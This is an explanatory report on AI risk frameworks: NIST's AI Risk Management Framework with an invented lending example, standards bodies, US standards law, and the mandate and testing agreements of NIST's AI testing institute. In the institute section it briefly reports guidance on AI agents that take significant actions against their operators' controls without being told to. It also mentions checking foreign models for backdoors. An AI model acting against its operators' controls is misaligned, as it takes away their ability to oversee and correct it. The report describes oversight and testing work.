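# AI risk frameworks and the standards bodies and government institutes that issue them

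## Which bodies issue AI risk frameworks, and what kinds of document are they?

An AI risk framework is a document that helps an organisation find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Government agencies, standards organisations and international bodies publish these frameworks, along with related standards, testing guides and laws. Most of these documents are voluntary. A few are binding from the start, and some voluntary ones become binding later, when a statute or contract refers to them.

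The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. The table lists the AI RMF and the other main documents as of December 2026. For GAO, ISO and IEC, IEEE, the OECD and the EU, the date is that of the edition named, which may have been amended since.

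| Body | Type of body | Document | Version and date | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement agency | AI RMF | 1.0, 26 January 2023; under revision | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | No |
| NIST | Measurement agency | Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 | The same, for generative AI | No |
| NIST | Measurement agency | TEVV-Athlon evaluation framework (NIST AI 200-2) | First public draft, 7 August 2026 | Evaluators of AI systems | No |
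| NIST | Measurement agency | Taxonomy of attacks on AI (SP 2400-102) | Draft, 9 November 2026 | People who build, evaluate or govern AI systems | No |
| CAISI (now CAISSI), part of NIST | Testing institute | Benchmark evaluation practices (NIST AI 800-2) | First public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Evaluators of language models | No |
| CAISSI, part of NIST | Testing institute | Practices for evaluating uplift (SP 2400-801) | First public draft, 24 November 2026 | Evaluators of AI models | No |
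| CAISSI, CISA and NSA | Testing institute and security agencies | Key practices for AI incidents | October 2026 | Organisations that train and evaluate AI agents | No |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Bank regulator | Supervisory framework for banks' use of AI | 2026 | Bank examiners | Guides examiners' reviews of banks |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | White House budget office | Circular A-119, on standards of every kind | 27 January 2016 | Federal agencies | Yes, on agencies |
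| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress's audit office | AI Accountability Framework | June 2021 | Federal agencies and others | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Testing institute | Document on AI incident response | 1.0 | Policymakers; organisations that deploy and operate AI | No |
| ISO and IEC | Standards organisations | ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition, December 2023 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Only through a law or contract |
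| IEEE | Standards organisation | IEEE 7000 | 2021 | Organisations that design systems | Only through a law or contract |
| OECD | Intergovernmental organisation | AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | Governments and AI organisations | No |
| European Union | Lawmaker | AI Act | 2024 | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Yes |

Since 29 September 2026 the US government has told its agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", and several of the American titles above follow that order. But NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last altered on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI RMF under its old name. NIST's testing institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

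NIST itself issues the documents. The NIST AI Consortium, which NIST gave its current name in May 2026, is a group of outside organisations that advises and does research.

### Four kinds of document

A framework sets out steps or outcomes for managing risk, usually without a pass mark. The AI RMF (NIST, 2023) groups these under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which organisations of any size, in any sector, can apply as they see fit. Because it has no pass mark, the AI RMF is easy to adopt, but an outsider learns little from a company's statement that it "follows the AI RMF". A profile adapts a framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the generative AI profile of 2024 and a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a critical infrastructure profile.

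A technical standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed under set procedures, often in terms that someone can check. The obvious AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, which sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles and reviews, not for its products. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. Checking against a standard is called conformity assessment, whether the maker or an outside body does it.

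OMB (2016), the circular that governs how US federal agencies use standards, defines the term broadly. It includes test methods, terminology, labelling and management practices, but excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. It also asks agencies to prefer performance standards, which specify the result a product must achieve, over prescriptive ones, which specify how to build it. A performance standard for a lock might set the number of minutes it must withstand a drill, while a prescriptive one would name the grade of steel.

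Testing guidance is narrower than either, and tells evaluators how to run a measurement so that the result is meaningful. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on automated benchmarks, in which software gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. It says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) put the institute's latest draft out for comment. That draft covers uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Neither draft sets a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could follow both, find that its model is dangerous, and still release it.

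A binding rule creates legal duties and penalties. The EU's AI Act is the leading example, and it relies on standards for much of its technical detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law.

Some documents fall between these kinds. OCC (2026) wrote its framework for bank examiners to use when they evaluate how a bank uses AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. Its topics include risk classification, human control, outside vendors, testing and internal audit. A bank would be unwise to treat the framework as optional, whatever its formal status, because the bank's examiner will be using it.

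### Four kinds of issuer

NIST was founded in 1901 and is the United States' national institute for metrology, the science of measurement, according to StandardsPortal, a site of the American National Standards Institute. It has no AI inspectors and cannot fine a developer or keep a model off the market.

A testing institute examines AI models itself and usually publishes its methods as well as its results. One example is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. According to NIST's page on the center, its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works with developers through voluntary agreements, so a company can decline. It also evaluates foreign models. NIST reported that the institute evaluated the Chinese model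 DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, when it was still called CAISI. The institute did not need the developer's cooperation because anyone can download the model's weights.

In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) showed two arms of its AI work, CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory. The laboratory leads the AI RMF. Other countries also have testing institutes like CAISI. Japan AISI has published a document on AI incident response for policymakers and for organisations that run AI systems, and says explicitly that it is not a list of best practices.

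Standards organisations such as ISO, IEC and IEEE are non-governmental bodies that run the process through which experts from companies, universities and governments write standards. Among the issuers, only regulators have legal power over others. For example, the OCC has power over national banks, and the European Commission has power over providers of general-purpose AI models.

The table also includes bodies other than these four. OMB instructs other agencies, GAO audits them, and the OECD is a forum where governments agree on principles. Issuers also publish jointly. In October 2026, the National Security Agency's AI security centre joined CAISSI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents (NSA, 2026). *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) counts ten key practices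 in the guidance, all voluntary. Being issued by three agencies, two of them concerned with security, does not make the guidance any more binding.

### How a consensus standard is made

Someone proposes a standard, and the members of the standards organisation decide whether to take it on. A working group of experts writes a draft. The organisation circulates the draft for comment, the group works through the objections, and after one or more rounds the members vote. At ISO and IEC, the members are national bodies, one per country. Under the two organisations' joint rules, a full draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

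US policy does not treat every private standard as a consensus standard. OMB looks for five features in the process:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part on equal terms;
- balance, so that no single interest dominates the decisions;
- due process, including notice of meetings and enough time to review drafts;
- an impartial route for procedural appeals;
- consensus, meaning "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

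An agency that writes its own document can consult widely and still decide the contents itself. For the AI RMF, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview says the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 contributing organisations, and it calls the result a "consensus resource". That may be a fair description of the mood, but the process NIST describes has no ballot, and NIST made the decisions after contributors commented.

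NIST's current drafts follow the same pattern. NIST gave the public 60 days to comment on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and 39 days to comment on its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2026). The comment period for the draft on uplift is 90 days and ends on 22 February 2027.

The difference matters most when government policy changes. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, and NIST is now revising the framework. A president cannot order changes to an ISO standard. However, an agency can publish without waiting for national delegations to agree, and it can release the document for free. Many standards organisations sell theirs, so before agencies write a standard into a regulation, OMB asks them to consider whether the people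 it affects can obtain a copy.

The two routes also connect through one of the consortium's six task groups, which works on what NIST calls "zero drafts". These are preliminary standards, made as complete as possible and intended for submission to the private standards process. NIST can therefore write the first draft of a standard, but it has no power to adopt it.

### The preference for private standards

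That division of labour is deliberate. Section 12(d) of the U.S. *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. (President Clinton signed the Act on 7 March 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports* page.) An agency may use something else if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send OMB an explanation.

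Circular A-119 gives agencies instructions for applying the Act. The circular is older than the Act, which wrote its existing policy into law, and the current version dates from January 2016. OMB defines "impractical" broadly, to cover a standard that would fail to meet the agency's needs and one that would be less useful than another. If no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may write its own or ask a standards organisation to develop one.

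The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) found that agencies were using 83 government-unique standards in place of consensus ones in fiscal year 2024. The count excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. Agencies added two such standards that year and withdrew none. One of the two was a labelling rule for packages of button batteries, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote because no existing standard met the requirements Congress had set.

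Eighty-three is a small number for a whole government, but it can leave out government standards used where no similar consensus standard exists, because the reporting instructions don't require agencies to list them. AI still lacks many consensus standards. A 2026 report for NIST lists terminology, testing methods, risk management, security, transparency and training data among the areas in urgent need of standards. The preference for private standards applies only where one exists, so until more are written, agencies have good reason to use what NIST has published.

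### Why NIST has influence without regulatory power

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI with public and private organisations. The text is now in the U.S. Code under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Congress asked for methods of developing AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks, for common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and bias, and for case studies. The framework had to align with international standards where appropriate, and NIST could not require any specific technology product. NIST published the framework, called the AI RMF, on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline.

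In the same Act, Congress required NIST to take part in developing AI standards and to update the framework periodically. The framework is voluntary for its users, but NIST was required to write it.

Under the 1995 Act, NIST also coordinates federal agencies' standards work with that of industry. Agencies that depart from consensus standards send their explanations to OMB through NIST. According to StandardsPortal, NIST has no control over what other agencies do in standardisation. It does have technical staff on the committees, and it provides guidance that agencies can use instead of starting from scratch.

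Finally, bodies with more power than NIST can adopt its work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF, which NIST has already published, so Congress would not have to write its own risk controls. NIST also reports that CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. A company that wants to sell to the government may then have to take NIST's tests into account, even though NIST cannot make it take one.

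## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask an organisation to do?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first defines risk and describes the qualities of a trustworthy AI system. The second, which NIST calls the Core, lists outcomes for an organisation to reach, such as knowing which AI systems it runs and being able to switch them off.

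NIST defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. This includes both chatbots and spam filters.

### Risk and risk tolerance

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The consequences can be good or bad, though most of the framework concerns bad ones. It covers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment, so a company that counts only its own losses leaves out most of the harms in the framework.

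NIST gives no formula for combining the likelihood and size of a harm. Many organisations multiply the two, which can understate the risk of a rare loss large enough to bankrupt them. Suppose one fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and another has a 1-in-10 chance of causing $50,000. Multiplying gives $10,000 a year for the rare fault and $5,000 for the common one, which makes the rare fault twice as bad. A firm that could absorb several losses of $50,000, but would go bankrupt after one of $10 million, has good reason to treat the rare fault as far worse than that.

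Organisations often lack reliable numbers for a risk's likelihood and severity. NIST warns that laboratory results may not hold in real use, that a supplier may not disclose how it tested its model, and that people can game a measure once it matters to them. If an AI system replaces human work, the organisation also needs to know how well people did that work, which is hard to establish when the system does the job differently. NIST adds that failing to measure a risk doesn't show that it is high or low.

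Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organisations should follow the law and their sector's guidelines where these exist, and otherwise set a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be much help in some settings while questions about tolerance remain unresolved.

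NIST comes close to setting a limit in one passage, where it says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage that risk. Its examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. NIST does not say how likely or how large a catastrophe must be to count, and it leaves the judgement to the organisation that wants to release the system.

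### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST breaks trustworthiness into seven characteristics:

- **Valid and reliable:** the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it over time.
- **Safe:** under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** the system resists unauthorised access, and it keeps working or fails gracefully when something unexpected happens.
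- **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its results.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how the system works and what its output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** the organisation has looked for harmful bias and discrimination and has reduced them.

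In the framework, validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. If a model predicts loan repayment no better than a coin toss, explaining clearly how it works won't make it trustworthy.

NIST distinguishes between three similar terms. Transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. Someone refused a loan might want to be told that a model scored their application (transparency), how the model calculates a score (explainability), and that they were refused because they had too much existing debt (interpretability).

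The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, particularly when data are sparse, and the most accurate model available may be hard to interpret. NIST says that analysis can reveal such tradeoffs but can't determine how to resolve them, because that depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to make these choices openly and in a way they can justify.

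NIST qualifies fairness more than any other characteristic of trustworthy AI. An organisation can reduce bias between demographic groups and still have an unfair system, for example because people with disabilities cannot use it. Bias can also arise without prejudice, from an institution's existing practices, unrepresentative data, or the way people read a system's output and fill in what is missing.

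### The four functions

The Core has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and plans for problems with suppliers | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes a system's purpose, setting, limits, benefits and possible harms | 5 | 18 |
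| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions apply mainly to particular systems. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, then do Map, and then Measure or Manage, repeating the work as the system and its uses change. This order is only a suggestion. Once an organisation has a governance structure, it may take the functions in any order and skip some subcategories.

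Each subcategory is a sentence or two long. Under Govern 2.3, for example, an organisation's executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A company could meet this by having a named executive approve each launch, so the decision does not fall by default to the engineers who built the system.

For Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it found under Map, starting with the most significant, and records the risks it will not or cannot measure. This record is useful because test reports tend to list what the testers tried, and an executive deciding whether to sign off also needs to know what nobody tested.

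Under Manage 2.4, an organisation needs a working way to override, disconnect or deactivate an AI system that stops behaving as intended, and the people responsible for doing so must know that it is their job. A hospital or a bank, for example, must decide in advance who can turn the system off at night and how work will continue without it.

About half of the 72 subcategories call for documentation. Good records help colleagues, auditors and courts find out what a company knew and when, but a well-documented system can still be dangerous. Measure 2.6 is more demanding than most. It calls for the organisation to demonstrate, before deployment, that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, although the organisation chooses that tolerance itself.

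### An example: a lender tests a language model

This example and its numbers are invented. A lender wants a language model to read loan applications, refuse the weakest and pass the rest to its staff. The lender worries that the model will wrongly refuse people who would have repaid, and especially that it will do so more often in one group of applicants than in another.

| Step | What the lender does | Where it belongs in the AI RMF |
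|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the lending laws that apply and makes its chief risk officer responsible for the decision | Govern 1.1 and 2.3 |
| 2 | Writes down what the model will do, for whom, and whom it might harm | Map 1.1 |
| 3 | Sets its tolerance: the rates of wrongful refusal in the two groups may differ by at most 2 percentage points | Map 1.5 |
| 4 | Runs the model on the old applications of 2,000 borrowers who repaid, 1,000 from each group; the model refuses 60 in group A and 110 in group B | Measure 2.11 |
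| 5 | Compares the gap with its tolerance and decides not to deploy | Manage 1.1 |
| 6 | Finds a cause, corrects it and tests again on 2,000 new files; the model refuses 58 in group A and 70 in group B | Manage 1.3, then Measure 2.11 |
| 7 | Decides again; if it deploys, it monitors refusals, lets applicants appeal and keeps a way to switch the model off | Manage 1.1, 2.4 and 4.1 |

In the first test, the model wrongly refused 6% of group A and 11% of group B, a gap of 5 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 2.6 and 7.4 points, entirely above the lender's tolerance.

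The lender's staff then find that the model rates people lower if they hold several part-time jobs, and such people are more common in group B. They rewrite the model's instructions. In the second test the rates are 5.8% and 7.0%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

The measured gap of 1.2 points is below 2, but the margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the true gap could be as high as 3.3. NIST asks for measures of uncertainty but does not say how they should affect the decision, so two lenders could both follow the AI RMF and decide differently. One might deploy at this point. A more cautious one might first test 8,000 people from each group, which would cut the margin to about 0.8 points, and deploy only if the whole range fell below 2.

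The test is also limited because all the files come from people to whom the lender's staff gave a loan. The staff may have wrongly refused many others, but nobody knows whether those people would have repaid, so the lender cannot use their files in the same way. For the same reason, it cannot easily tell whether the model is fairer than the staff. The lender would record these limits under Measure 1.1.

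The lender chose the tolerance, which is the most important number in the example. A competitor with a tolerance of 8 points could have deployed the original model after the first test. Users may perform the framework's functions in any order, so a lender could also choose its tolerance after seeing the test result.

Other rules may limit that freedom. US law forbids several kinds of discrimination in lending, and if the lender is a national bank, its examiners can use the OCC's framework, which covers credit decisions. NIST tells users to follow any such rules but does not supply them.

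### What the AI RMF leaves out

The AI RMF does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk for any particular kind of system. It also does not specify a minimum set of subcategories that an organisation must complete to say it uses the framework.

NIST provides no way to certify an organisation against the AI RMF. The framework contains no audit procedure, and users have no duty to report their results to NIST or to the public. A company that wants a certificate from an outside auditor has to use a certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

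Risk management also needs commitment from senior managers and the right incentives, and NIST says that using the AI RMF will not by itself produce either. If the lender pays its managers a bonus for launching the model by June, the framework can help a worried employee explain their concerns, but it doesn't give them the power to delay the launch.

### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

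The Playbook is an online companion to the AI RMF. For each subcategory, it suggests actions, questions to answer in the organisation's records, and further reading. Like the framework, it is voluntary. In a description of its plans for security guidance, NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as suit them. The Playbook is the natural place for the lender to look for ways to test fairness, since Measure 2.11 calls for little more than evaluating fairness and bias and recording the results.

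The Generative AI Profile of July 2024, also called AI 600-1, is still the current version. It covers models that produce text, images and other content, and it suggests more than 200 actions, which NIST matches to subcategories of the AI RMF. It names twelve risks:

1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence.
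3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content.
4. Leaks and misuse of personal data.
5. Environmental impacts, mainly from the computing power that models need.
6. Harmful bias, and homogenisation, in which outputs become too much alike.
7. Problems in how people and AI work together, such as trusting a model too much.
8. Damage to information integrity, including large-scale misinformation and disinformation.
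9. Weaker information security, for example because a model makes hacking easier.
10. Infringement of intellectual property.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content.
12. Suppliers' data and components that the organisation cannot properly check.

The second risk would matter to the lender because a language model might invent a missed payment when assessing an application. A test that only counts refusals in two groups would not show why the applicant was refused. The list is dated in one respect, since none of the twelve risks is specific to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and were much less capable in July 2024.

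### The planned profiles and security controls

NIST has three more documents in preparation, and none was final in early December 2026.

The profile of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is the earliest in its development. In a concept note of 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) proposed that it cover ordinary information technology, industrial control systems and operational technology, the equipment that monitors and runs physical processes. Failures in these settings can cut off power or injure people. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) gave examples of what the profile would cover, including AI that optimises a system's operation, keeps working at reduced capacity under bad conditions and alerts human supervisors. NIST has invited outsiders to join a group that will comment on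 the work. On 30 September 2026, NIST still listed only the concept note.

The Cyber AI Profile is further along. It adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, an older NIST document that organisations use to manage computer security, rather than the AI RMF. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published the preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile covers protecting AI systems from attack, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence.

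NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's page for the renamed project, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026.

The control overlays will be the most specific of the three. A control is a particular safeguard, such as a limit on who can change a system's settings. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies already have to apply to most of their information systems. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses:

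- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several AI agents together;
- developing AI systems.

These overlays could specify which safeguards an organisation should apply to a model's training data or to its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. That would be much closer to an instruction than anything in the AI RMF.

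The overlays are also late. NIST planned to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for two reports, one on the general method and one on predictive AI, with a full draft to follow. NIST last updated the project page on 20 October 2026, when it changed the overlays' name, and the page still had only the outline and a concept paper from August 2025.

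The Cyber AI Profile and the overlays cover security risks, such as an attacker stealing applicants' data. They do not cover the lender's 5-point gap in wrongful refusals, because the model can treat group B unfairly even when every security control works.

### Is the framework too general to act on?

NIST does not say which measure of fairness to use under Measure 2.11, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 70% in group B. The lender's model refuses everyone who would default, and wrongly refuses 6% of the applicants in each group who would repay. It therefore approves 75.2% of group A and 65.8% of group B. The lender would find no gap if it compared wrongful refusals and a gap of 9.4 points if it compared approvals, and it could record either test as an evaluation of fairness.

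NIST aimed to make the framework general enough to be useful for any AI technology in any sector, to work under different countries' laws, and to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". It also argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on where and how an AI system is used.

This is a convincing defence of leaving out thresholds. A 2-point limit on wrongful refusals doesn't apply to a model that compresses video, and an error rate that would be fine for a music recommendation could be fatal in a medical device. Any single limit that all these systems could meet would be too loose to protect anyone.

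The defence is weaker for procedure. NIST could have asked every user to set its tolerance before seeing the test results, which would make as much sense for a hospital as for a lender. It could also have asked for an outside check on high-risk systems. Instead, Measure 1.3 allows regular assessments by internal experts who did not build the system, by independent assessors, or by both. NIST could reply that small companies cannot afford outside assessors, and that organisations will ignore a voluntary document if it demands too much. That seems a fair reason not to insist on assessors, but writing down a number before a test takes almost no money or effort.

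NIST offers profiles as a way to make its general framework specific. An organisation can write one profile describing how it manages AI risk now and another describing how it wants to, then work on the differences. An industry can also write a profile for a shared use, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. NIST prescribes no format for profiles, but the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides one. It includes prompts to define success, state the system's expected use and say what is out of scope.

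Nearly four years after publishing the framework, NIST itself has finished only the Generative AI Profile, which applies across all sectors. So the objection is largely right about the current AI RMF, which gives a lender a good list of questions but leaves it to find most of the answers elsewhere.

### The instruction to revise the framework

The White House instructed NIST on 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* page. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026.

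The instruction, taken literally, would change little in the AI RMF itself. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in the heading of one category, Govern 3, and in an appendix that lists experts in those subjects among the people who help design AI systems. Measure 2.12 asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and managing models but does not mention the climate.

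A broader reading could remove more, including Measure 2.12, references elsewhere to demographically diverse teams, and much of the Generative AI Profile's material on information integrity and environmental impacts. It might also remove the fairness test in the lender example, though Measure 2.11 refers only to fairness and bias.

There is a reasonable case for the change, which the Action Plan presents as part of protecting free speech. To reduce misinformation, someone has to decide what is false, and a government document that encourages companies to make that decision may lead them to suppress lawful opinions. Workforce diversity is a contested political goal and is only indirectly connected to whether a particular system works. Companies and officials who object to those passages may be more willing to use the framework without them.

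One argument against removing subjects from the AI RMF is that NIST has a practical reason for wanting diverse teams, since people with different backgrounds notice different problems. Removing a subject also leaves the underlying problem in place. A chatbot that invents medical advice is still a problem for the company that runs it, whatever the government calls it, and a data centre uses the same amount of electricity after NIST deletes the subcategory about it. Finally, NIST presents the framework as the product of open consultation, and users may trust it less if each new administration can order the removal of subjects it dislikes.

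The argument for removal is strongest for the heading of Govern 3, because NIST could drop the political language and still ask for a mix of disciplines and experience. It is weakest for false content from generative models, which is a product defect as well as a political issue. NIST would also need to edit Govern 3 carefully, because deleting the whole category would remove Govern 3.2, which covers defining people's roles in overseeing AI systems.

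NIST had already planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. Under its numbering rules, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would be version 2.0.

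## What is the US government's AI testing institute, and what has it published?

NIST's AI testing institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had three names in three years. It received a new mandate when it was renamed in June 2025, and it was renamed again in autumn 2026 because of a presidential order about vocabulary.

### How the mandate changed

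President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that *US to evaluate upcoming models* equates with a model of roughly 1 trillion parameters. The order also told NIST to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

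President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement to report large training runs. The institute survived because it was based on a Commerce Department decision that the department had not reversed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026) replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, and the institute's current name follows that change.

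The table compares the tasks that the Commerce Department announced in 2023 with those that NIST now lists for CAISSI.

| Subject | AISI, 2023 | CAISSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | Emerging risks and known impacts of AI | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
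| Foreign models | Not a listed task | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, and any backdoors or covert foreign influence |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not a listed task |
| Other countries | Work with allied governments' institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of US technology, and help secure US dominance of international standards |

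Lutnick's stated reason, quoted by Mitchell, was that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This doesn't describe AISI very well, since it had no regulatory power and companies could ignore its guidance. A better argument for the narrower mandate is that a small office can't study every effect of AI on society, but it can find out whether a model can write a working cyberattack.

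The word "demonstrable" is more worrying, because testing a model before release is useful partly for revealing dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. The mandate does leave some room for other risks, since NIST introduces its three examples with "such as". The institute's October 2026 guidance with two security agencies deals with AI agents that, without being told to, take significant actions against their operators' controls, which need not involve hacking or weapons.

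The mandate also requires the institute to defend American AI companies against foreign regulators while testing their products. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

### What the testing agreements provide

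OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with AISI in August 2024. Each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The parties later renegotiated the terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about these three agreements that same month without explanation.

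Access before release gives a company time to fix what the testers find. The institute can also test versions of a model that the public never sees. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards turned off. System-level safeguards are protections around a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. Because a filter can lower a score by stopping the model from answering, testing without these safeguards gives a better measure of what the model could do for someone who got past them. The safeguards that the developers had trained into the models stayed active.

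The agreements don't require a company to get the institute's approval before release, and neither AI companies nor other parts of the government are legally required to act on its findings.

This limit mattered in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The institute is part of that department and, according to Transformer, appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Yet its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

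Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, though it may have given the companies findings that they didn't publish.

### The TRAINS taskforce

Testing for national security risks takes knowledge that a small institute is unlikely to have on staff. An evaluator judging whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear materials is dangerous has to ask someone who understands nuclear weapons, and many of those people work for the Department of Energy.

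The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other founding members came from the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy (including ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (including CISA), and Health and Human Services (through the National Institutes of Health).

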